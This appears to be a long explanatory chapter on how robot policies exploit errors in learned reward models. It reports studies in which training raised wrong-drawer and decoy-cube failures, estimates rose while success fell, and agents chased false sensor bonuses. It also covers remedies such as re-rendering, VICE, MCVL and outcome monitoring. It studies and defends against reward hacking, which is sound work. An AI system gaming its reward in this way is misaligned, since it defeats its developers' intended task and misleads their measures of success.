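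To test how the instruction affected Robometer's scores, Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions. With an instruction to pick up a cup, the scores fell below 0.02. With an instruction to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer scored 0.747 on average, while those that opened the top drawer scored 0.602. Robometer could distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but it could not match the instruction to the right drawer. RoboReward-8B had the same problem.

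Both models had trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction. But an instruction taken from another task usually differs from the video in obvious ways, so the model can reject it without identifying which of two similar objects the robot moved. Luo and colleagues recommend training on harder examples, in which the robot performs the instructed action on a different object in the scene.

These results also limit what we can conclude from the correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found. A more accurate reward model may well lead to more successes, but neither its accuracy nor the success rate shows which failures training has made more common.

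### Rewording the instruction

A reward model should give a video the same score when the instruction changes only in wording. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 cases from Lee and colleagues' test set and 21,673 paraphrases. In one example, the instructions were "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The same video scored 1 with one wording and 5 with the other.

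The table gives, for two kinds of paraphrase, the percentage of videos that received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) under different wordings. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other turned descriptions of an action into descriptions of its result, or the reverse.

| Model | Synonyms | Action or result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3 | 30.0 |
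| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 16.4 |
| RoboReward-4B | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3.4 | 11.4 |

The dedicated reward models were more consistent than these general-purpose ones. The comparison somewhat favours the dedicated models because the videos and scores came from the same sources and labelling process as RoboReward's training data, though the tasks were new.

Jeung and colleagues had models pick the best of several recorded attempts. Among models with similar average error, those with fewer contradictions in their scores picked attempts with more true progress. They did not train policies on the scores, so it is unclear how much these contradictions would harm a robot that learns from a single fixed wording.

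Consistent scores across rewordings of an instruction do not show that the scores reflect its meaning, because a model that made no use of the instruction would also score consistently. RoboReward-8B made some use of the instruction, since its scores were fairly accurate, but it rewarded the wrong drawer despite its consistency.

### Which outcomes training makes more common

Luo and colleagues explain the rise in wrong-drawer failures with a rule that needs only the original policy's attempts and their scores. Suppose the original policy produces attempt i with probability pᵢ, the reward model gives it a score of rᵢ, and training changes its probability to qᵢ. Training often maximises the average score minus a penalty for leaving the original policy:

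Σᵢ qᵢ rᵢ − β Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 if no probability has changed, and it grows as the new policy moves away from the original. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one attempt to another must not improve the total. The quantity rᵢ − β log(qᵢ/pᵢ) therefore has to be the same for every attempt, which gives

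qᵢ = pᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

An outcome c, such as opening the wrong drawer, covers many attempts. Adding up their probabilities gives

q(c) = p(c) · E[exp(r/β) | c] / E[exp(r/β)]

where the averages are over the original policy's attempts. If the penalty is strong, r/β is small and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so

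q(c) ≈ p(c) · (1 + (E[r | c] − E[r])/β)

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean score is above the mean for all attempts, and less common if it is below. In the drawer task, the overall mean was 0.32. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and other failures about 0.18. Successes score slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, but the rule implies that both will become more common at the expense of other failures.

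To test the rule, Luo and colleagues reweighted the original attempts until their average score rose as much as it had in training. This predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-drawer failures. Over all eight training runs on Robometer, the actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The prediction is only approximate because the algorithm did not apply exactly this penalty. Reweighting also cannot account for movements that the original policy never made.

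### What an outcome competes with

The comparison with all attempts assumes that a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt. That assumption did not hold in a second simulated task, where the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The original policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so a change in that choice would replace stacks of the target with stacks of the decoy. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for stacking the target and stacking the decoy.

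Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training on Robometer. The last column gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot stacked the decoy, before and after training.

| Target's position | Decoy's colour | Score for target stacks | Score for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | 0.55 | 0.67 | 20 → 69 |
| Second | Near-red | 0.73 | 0.52 | 18 → 0 |
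| First | Near-red or blue | 0.67 | About 0.45 | 18 → 0 |

All three predictions were correct. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position. With the near-red decoy, position affected the score more than which cube the robot had stacked, so training favoured whichever cube was in the second position. When Luo and colleagues trained on the true outcome instead, decoy stacks disappeared in every arrangement.

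Robometer could tell the cubes apart much better when the decoy was blue than when it was near-red. The policy had the same position preference with both decoys, so the low scores for stacking the blue decoy taught it to choose the target's position even when the decoy was near-red. Whether a policy learns to exploit a reward error can therefore depend on what else it is learning.

The middle row also shows why engineers have to identify the right competitor. Decoy stacks averaged 0.52 in that arrangement, above the mean of 0.34 for all attempts. That comparison would have predicted more decoy stacks, but they fell to zero.

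### When success itself falls

Under the same formula, success can also fall. As the penalty weakens, the highest scores count for more and the averages for less. Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy starts with 15 per cent successes scoring 0.6 each, 15 per cent wrong-object failures scoring 0.7 each, and 70 per cent other failures scoring 0.1 each. The formula then gives the following percentages.

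| 1/β | Success | Wrong object | Other failures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 70 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 25 | 31 | 44 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 33 | 54 | 13 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 27 | 72 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 5 | 95 | 0 | 0.70 |

At first, successes and wrong-object failures both rise because there are many low-scoring attempts to replace. Once few of those are left, wrong-object failures can grow only by replacing successes. The average score rises throughout. At 1/β = 5, the success rate has more than doubled, but by 1/β = 30 the robot performs worse than at the start.

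Luo and colleagues observed such a fall in a more restricted version of the drawer task. They froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed sets of random numbers for the policy to turn into movements. Training could then shift nearly all of the selector's probability to the few sets with the highest scores. The table gives the number of attempts with each outcome before and after training on Robometer. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms.

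| Training run | Attempts | Successes | Wrong drawer | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO 1 | 32 | 4 → 3 | 9 → 24 | 0.41 → 0.71 |
| PPO 2 | 32 | 11 → 2 | 4 → 28 | 0.39 → 0.81 |
| PPO 3 | 32 | 6 → 2 | 6 → 28 | 0.34 → 0.77 |
| GRPO 1 | 64 | 12 → 4 | 8 → 54 | 0.30 → 0.79 |
| GRPO 2 | 64 | 10 → 4 | 14 → 53 | 0.36 → 0.78 |

In PPO 2, PPO 3 and GRPO 1, the fall in success was larger than chance would easily explain. Robometer had tracked success loosely beforehand, and if that is close enough, these three runs meet the full definition. When Luo and colleagues trained the selector on true completion, success rose in all five cases, and so did Robometer's score.

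The high score also became a less reliable sign of success, as earlier sections described for frozen estimates. Before training in GRPO 1, 12 of the 20 attempts that opened one of the two drawers far enough succeeded, compared with 4 of 58 afterwards.

Success also fell in four stacking runs with LIV, an older model that compares the final image with the instruction. In one run, successes fell from 24 to 3 out of 64 attempts while LIV's score rose. But when the selector trained on the true outcome, successes rose to between 51 and 63 out of 64 and LIV's score fell. LIV was therefore probably a poor estimate from the start, which makes these runs weaker examples of training spoiling an estimate.

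The 20 training runs with the selector covered both tasks and both reward models, and wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of them. That proportion is not an estimate of how common the problem is elsewhere, because Luo and colleagues chose tasks in which a robot could easily act on the wrong object.

### A check before training

The rule suggests a test that engineers can run before any training:

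1. Run the original policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score each attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person can label the videos. When the original policy was tested on the physical arm, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59 and all attempts averaged 0.10, so the check would have given a warning there too.

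The check predicted correctly in all nine studies that fine-tuned the whole policy, and seven of those predictions were made before training. But four of the studies started from the original drawer policy and four others from the same stacking policy, so the nine results are not independent.

The check also works only for failures that the original policy already produces and that someone has labelled. If a robot learned during training to hold its claw between the camera and the object, the check would miss this unless the original attempts included it. A warning also doesn't show whether success will rise or fall, because that depends on which outcome has the highest scores and on how far training goes.

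### Putting the other objects back

A wrong-drawer attempt scores highly because a drawer has visibly opened. Luo and colleagues removed this evidence from the images. After each attempt, they restored the simulator to each frame that Robometer scores, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and rendered the image again. They then scored the new images with the same frozen Robometer. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer closed, so the attempt appeared to have achieved nothing.

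On the original drawer policy's attempts, this lowered the mean score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The score for successes hardly changed. Training on the new scores then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had risen to 69 per cent, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the physical arm, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

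To test whether rendering the images a second time was enough by itself, Luo and colleagues repeated the procedure without moving any objects back. Wrong-object failures increased in both tasks. In two of the three stacking control runs, successes also fell from 24 out of 128 attempts to 1, while decoy stacks rose from 26 to about 90. These two runs probably also meet the full definition of deterioration, because successes had scored well above average before training and the attempts that replaced them were of a kind that scored even higher. Unlike the drawer runs with the selector, these stacking runs trained the whole policy.

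Simpler repairs failed. One gave no reward if any object not named in the instruction moved by more than a millimetre. But 85 of the original policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer at least that far, so training with this rule reduced successes to 25 out of 512. Another repair subtracted Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for the real instruction. This ranked most wrong-drawer failures above successes, because Robometer also gave the successes higher scores for "open the top drawer".

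Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 labelled attempts and used its estimate of success as the reward for the second starting policy. The success rate rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. However, the classifier was specific to this task, and some of the labelled attempts came from policies trained on learned rewards, so its training data included examples of the mistakes it had to detect.

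Although re-rendering doesn't require such labels, it needs a simulator that can restore each scene and someone who knows which objects the instruction names. It also hides side effects. A robot that opened the correct drawer and knocked over a vase would receive the same reward as one that opened the drawer and left the vase alone, because the re-rendered images would show the vase upright.

The fine-tuning experiments covered two simulated tasks and used policies that were built for each task and had low success rates at the start. The policies run on the physical arm were also fine-tuned entirely in simulation. A more capable starting policy might behave differently. If it already opened the right drawer in most attempts, its mean score would be close to the score of a success. Wrong-drawer failures that scored slightly lower could then fall below the mean, and the rule would predict that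 training makes them rarer.

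## Keeping the estimate tied to the task

Re-rendering the scene removes only one error, the reward for moving the wrong object. Other remedies address other causes, and a remedy for one cause can be useless against another. The estimate may be out of date, or its training data may have lacked the failures that the policy now produces. Training may push the policy towards the estimate's largest errors, or faulty rewards may spoil an estimate that was initially good.

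### Refreshing an estimate that is out of date

The direct remedy for a frozen estimate is to keep labelling the policy's current behaviour and refitting the estimate to the new labels. Two early experiments on Atari video games compared this with leaving the estimate frozen. The agents never received the games' own scores, so the researchers could use them to measure outcomes.

Christiano and colleagues tried a variant of their method that collected all its comparisons between clips at the beginning of training. In *Pong*, a simple tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won. The agent still ended up better than a beginner, so its learning had stalled but its play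 had not deteriorated.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) report a more serious case in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents first imitated a human player, then trained on a reward model that kept learning from new comparisons. In most runs a program made the comparisons, up to 6,800 of them, by preferring the clip with the higher game score. For each of the nine games, Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it. None of the new agents did significantly better than agents whose reward model had kept learning. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* they did much worse, and their predicted reward rose while their game scores plummeted.

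These frozen models had learned from an entire training run, including the later stages when the agent was skilled. But the labels had corrected only the first agent's mistakes, and the second agent could find others. When labelling continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation, although the game score sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong.

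Such drops are hard to avoid, because nobody can label an exploit before the agent starts using it. Ibarz and colleagues picked clips at random, so if 1 per cent of clips show an exploit, only about 2 in 100 pairs of clips include it. They also requested fewer labels as training went on, so an exploit that appeared late would take longer to correct.

The new labels have to come from outcomes. Suppose engineers save effort by letting the estimate label the new attempts itself. With a squared error, refitting changes each weight w in proportion to

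(e(x) − y) · ∂e(x)/∂w

where e(x) is the estimate for input x and y is the label. If y is the estimate's own output, the bracket is zero and nothing changes. Rounding the output to a verdict of success or failure is worse. The light-seeking robot's distant orbit scores 0.8, which rounds to 1, so refitting would raise its score further. In the earlier invented example, an outcome measurement would supply 0.1 and lower it.

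Whether engineers should keep the old labels depends on the type of error. The old labels are still correct for the old images if the policy has reached unfamiliar ones, but they conflict with the new labels if a reading has changed its meaning. In the invented example, suppose the estimator is fitted to equal numbers of old labels of 0.8 and new labels of 0.1. It would output 0.45 for the left sensor alone, which is less than the 0.5 for both sensors, so facing the light would again score higher than orbiting. If only a fifth of the examples were new, the output would be 0.66 and orbiting would still score best. Discarding all the old labels is also risky, because refitting to current behaviour alone can produce a stable but wrong estimate.

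Refreshing the reward model with new labels cannot help when the labels are misleading. In games that require exploration, Ibarz and colleagues' annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The resulting reward models had "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. More labels of the same kind would probably have made the problem worse.

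### Adding the policy's own failures

A *success classifier* is a reward model that estimates the probability that an image shows a finished task. Engineers can easily photograph finished tasks for its training set, but not every way to fail. A policy rewarded by the classifier may therefore reach a failure that is missing from the training set and that the classifier scores as a success.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, take the examples of failure from the policy itself. Their method, VICE, repeatedly runs the policy, trains the classifier to distinguish the user's examples of success from the states the policy has just reached, and trains the policy on the new scores. If the drawer robot learned to seek out wood grain because it scored highly, images of wood grain would join the failures and their score would fall, without anyone having to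 notice the problem.

The baseline was a classifier trained once, on examples of success and on states reached by random movement. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, for the version of each method that aims to reach the goal at least once.

| Simulated task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
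| Four-legged robot walking to a goal | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started 3 metres from its goal, so training on the fixed classifier left it further away, on average, than where it started. But the result varied a lot between runs, and in the other version of the test the robot finished 2.71 metres away. Fu and colleagues do not report whether the classifier's score stayed high. VICE did better than the true signal on two tasks, probably because its scores rise gradually as the robot approaches the goal, while the true signal is 0 until the robot arrives.

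In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) adapted VICE for a real robot arm and added human feedback. At regular intervals, the software showed a person the highest-scoring image since the last question and asked whether it showed a success. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Source of new examples | Mug onto coaster | Cloth over box | Book onto shelf |
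|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed classifier) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Policy's states as failures | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Person's answers | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The person answered only 25 to 75 questions per task, and training took between 90 minutes and 4 hours. Avi Singh and colleagues also tried asking about the images the classifier was least certain about, but this worked less well. The policy is trained to reach high-scoring states, so the errors that harm it are failures to which the classifier gives a high probability of success.

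VICE has an obvious difficulty once the robot starts to succeed, because the classifier then trains on real successes as if they were failures. Suppose g(x) is how often an image occurs among the user's examples and p(x) is how often it occurs among the policy's. If both sets count equally, the best possible classifier gives

D(x) = g(x) / (g(x) + p(x))

Consider only the final images of the book task, and suppose half of the user's examples show the book in the left slot and half in the right. If the robot always uses the left slot, that placement scores 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or about 0.33, while the right slot scores 1. Training then pushes the robot away from the left slot, even though that placement is correct. If the robot used both slots equally, each would score 0.5, which would be the best it could achieve and would not mean it failed half the time.

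Fu and colleagues build a correction into the classifier:

D(s, a) = p_θ(s, a) / (p_θ(s, a) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and p_θ is the learned part that represents success. In theory, p_θ recovers the probability of success once training has converged, even though D has fallen to 0.5. A real training run may stop well before convergence. Whenever the person confirmed a success, Avi Singh and colleagues also added that image to the user's examples. The image then appears in both sets, which keeps its score from falling towards 0.

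Early in training the difficulty is the reverse. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) explains that the classifier can become too accurate to give useful guidance, because recognising an unskilled robot's images is easier than reaching the goal. If every attempt scores almost 0, the robot cannot tell which ones came closer. Avi Singh and colleagues dealt with this by blending pairs of training images and their labels, which makes the scores change more gradually. For example, a blend of 70 per cent success and 30 per cent failure gets the label 0.7.

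Using outcome labels avoids counting successes as failures. Luo and colleagues multiplied Robometer's score by the output of their small classifier, trained on labelled attempts. The second starting policy for the drawer task succeeded in 118 of 512 attempts. After five training runs on the combined score, successes ranged from 192 to 201, compared with 150 to 172 after training on Robometer alone.

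Adding examples of failure cannot overcome perceptual aliasing. In the light-seeking robot, a reading from the left sensor alone would appear among both the successes and the failures. Asking a person does not help either if they see only the same ambiguous image.

### Limiting how much training relies on the estimate

Engineers can also leave the errors in place and try to keep the policy away from them, but this works only if they have located the errors correctly.

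An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately for the same purpose. Each of the critics that ruined MolmoAct2's choice of actions was an ensemble of ten. Subtracting a multiple of the networks' standard deviation from their average protects the policy only if their outputs differ where they are wrong. Suppose five networks score a picture of wood grain at 0.9 and five score it at 0.3. Their average is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.3, so subtracting one standard deviation halves the score. But ten estimators fitted to the light-seeking robot's original behaviour would all output 0.8 for the left sensor alone, and their outputs would still match when the robot moved into its distant orbit.

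Paired critics depend on a similar assumption. Disagreement has also been an unreliable guide to which clips people should label. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing clips by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than choosing at random.

Penalising departures from the original policy rests on the assumption that harmful behaviour differs more from the original than useful improvements do. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this assumption in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. The penalised score is J − λD, where J is the observed reward, D is the difference from the original policy and λ is the weight of the penalty. In an invented example, the original policy earns 10, a real improvement earns 14 with D = 2, and an exploit earns 30 with D = 4. The improvement beats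 the original only if 14 − 2λ > 10, so λ must be below 2. It beats the exploit only if 14 − 2λ > 30 − 4λ, so λ must be above 8, and no weight satisfies both conditions. If the exploit had D = 12 instead, any weight between 1.6 and 2 would work.

Opryshko and colleagues looked for a suitable weight in four small grid worlds, with ten runs in each. They used two measures of difference and two ways of deriving policies from learned values. In one world, no weight worked in any run. In the most favourable world, a suitable weight existed in 40 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the method. They compared finished policies rather than training new ones with the penalty, so the test shows whether a penalty could rank the policies correctly, but not which policies training with the penalty would produce.

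Distance from the original policy was also a poor warning sign in the drawer task. Luo and colleagues found that policies trained on Robometer, which increased wrong-drawer failures, ended about as far from the original as policies trained on rewards that did not. Training more gently on Robometer only slowed the increase in these failures.

Stopping training early helps only if success rises before it falls and someone measures it. It might have prevented the drop in performance in the three Atari games, which came only when the agents learned to exploit the frozen model. It would not have prevented the extra wrong-drawer failures, which rose alongside successes from the first checkpoint that Luo and colleagues tested. In the invented light-seeking example, success falls from the first step, so there is no good time to stop.

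### Judging an experience before learning from it

Updating a value estimate with new experience does harm if the new rewards are wrong. Suppose the drawer's position sensor occasionally jams and reports that the drawer is fully open. A critic that keeps learning will eventually assign high value to whatever actions jam the sensor. Opryshko and colleagues designed Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) for cases like this. It uses what the agent has already learned to decide whether to add a new experience to the training data.

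The agent first trains a reward model and a critic on a starting set of experiences that contains no exploits. Each later experience consists of a situation, an action, the observed reward and the next situation. MCVL handles it as follows:

1. If the reward model predicted the reward closely enough, accept the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent. Train one on the existing data and the other on the same data plus the new experience, for the same number of updates.
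3. Run both resulting policies in a simulator from the same starting positions.
4. Score both with the current reward model and critic, which stay frozen during the comparison.
5. Accept the experience if the policy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If it scores worse, discard the experience and restart the attempt.
6. Continue ordinary training on the accepted data.

The score for a simulated run of n steps is

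G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

where R is the reward model and Q is the critic. If the jammed sensor pays a large bonus, the copy that learns from it will go back to jam the sensor. The current reward model has never encountered the bonus, so it gives this behaviour a low score and MCVL rejects the experience. A new grip that opens the drawer faster should score well and pass.

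The long rehearsal is necessary because the policy changes only after the critic has started to assign the exploit a high value. Opryshko and colleagues found that comparing the policy before and after a single update was therefore unreliable. The second copy is also needed. In an early version, they compared the rehearsed policy with the current one, and the rehearsed policy sometimes did better only because it had trained for longer.

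If each policy's score is within ε of its true return, accepting an experience can leave the policy at most 2ε worse than rejecting it would have. This bound covers a single comparison, so small losses could still accumulate over many accepted experiences.

The robot-control tests added a false bonus to three standard simulations.

| Robot | What triggers the bonus | Bonus | Training time without and with MCVL |
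|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | Holding a hidden button: the tip stays in a small region for 15 steps | 50, once | 75 and 135 minutes |
| Four-legged walker | Saturated accelerometers: contact force above 400 at a forward speed above 3.5 | 10 times the contact force | 68 and 206 minutes |
| Two-legged runner | Failing optical-flow sensor: front tip below −0.23 at a speed above 6 | 1 per millimetre below zero | 65 and 272 minutes |

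An optical-flow sensor estimates speed from how the ground moves past a camera, and can overestimate it when the sensor is too close to the ground. In these tests, the bonus is at least 230 points per step for the runner and 4,000 for the walker. The outcome measurements excluded the bonuses.

Over ten runs per robot, agents trained with the ordinary learning algorithm exploited the false bonuses. Agents trained with MCVL performed about as well as those trained on the true reward, although the runner's average was slightly lower. The walker's result is less clear because chasing high contact forces made its training with the ordinary algorithm unstable.

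A simpler method did almost as well. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the starting data and trained the policy on it without any checks. This matched training on the true reward in five of their seven tasks, including all three robots. A frozen model cannot learn to predict a false bonus, so the robot results do not show that the checks are necessary. In one run with the walker, however, the policy exploited the frozen model's errors, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. Two of the ten walkers trained with MCVL finished below the worst one trained on the true reward, compared with three of the ten trained on the frozen model. For the runner, it was one with MCVL and three with the frozen model.

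The checks mattered more in a grid world where a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Nine of ten agents using the frozen reward model did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward. Agents using MCVL continued to perform as well as those trained on the true reward.

MCVL depends heavily on its starting data. For the robots, these data came from random movements, which were unlikely to hold the hidden button or reach the required speeds. In the grid worlds, random exploration soon found the exploits, so the agents needed to gather their first experiences in a safe version of each world. In the one world where Opryshko and colleagues skipped this stage, MCVL did no better than the ordinary algorithm.

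The drawer task would violate this assumption, because Robometer already gave the original policy high scores for opening the wrong drawer. A reward model fitted to these scores would predict them, so opening the wrong drawer would trigger no check.

The simulator must also distinguish real success from apparent success. In another grid world, stepping onto a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered. MCVL avoided the bucket only when its simulator tracked which plants were actually wet. The amount of training each check requires is another obstacle on a physical robot. For the walker, each check involved 20,000 training updates and up to 200,000 simulated steps, too many to carry out on real hardware.

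### Monitoring during training

Every remedy above can fail without lowering the estimate, so engineers need to compare the estimate with what the current policy actually does. Luo and colleagues recommend monitoring training with outcome measurements that are independent of the reward. In practice, engineers could do this as follows:

1. Choose an outcome measurement that doesn't use the reward model or depend on its camera view, such as a sensor in the drawer or a person who inspects the cabinet.
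2. List the failures that would matter, such as opening the wrong drawer or blocking the camera, and keep a category for everything else.
3. Run the original policy from a fixed set of starting conditions. Record the estimate and the outcome of each attempt.
4. Repeat this with the current policy at regular intervals during training.
5. Plot the average estimate, the success rate and the rate of each type of failure on the same time axis.
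6. Pause training if the estimate rises while success falls, or if a harmful type of failure becomes more common.

The fewer the attempts, the larger a change in the plot must be to distinguish it from chance. Suppose wrong-drawer failures rise from 14 to 25 per cent. With 512 independent attempts before and after, the margin of error on this change is about 5 points, so the rise is clear. With 40 independent attempts each time, the margin is about 17 points, so the rise could easily be chance.

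Engineers should also check how often attempts with similar scores succeed, since this can reveal a change in what the scores mean sooner than overall averages can. In the invented light-seeking example, spending a tenth of the time in the distant orbit lowered average nearness by only 0.04 overall, but lowered it by 0.13 when only the left sensor was on.

Successful attempts can also have harmful side effects. In the drawer task, training on Robometer raised the share of all attempts that opened the upper drawer by 15.7 percentage points. Of that rise, 4.8 points came from attempts that opened both drawers and counted as successes, and the rest came from wrong-drawer failures.

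A list of failures cannot include ones nobody has thought of, so someone should also watch the highest-scoring attempts. Luo and colleagues scored 20,992 attempts by the second starting policy and the policies trained from it. In 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, the policy opened the wrong drawer. Anyone watching those 16 videos would have found the problem without knowing in advance what to count.
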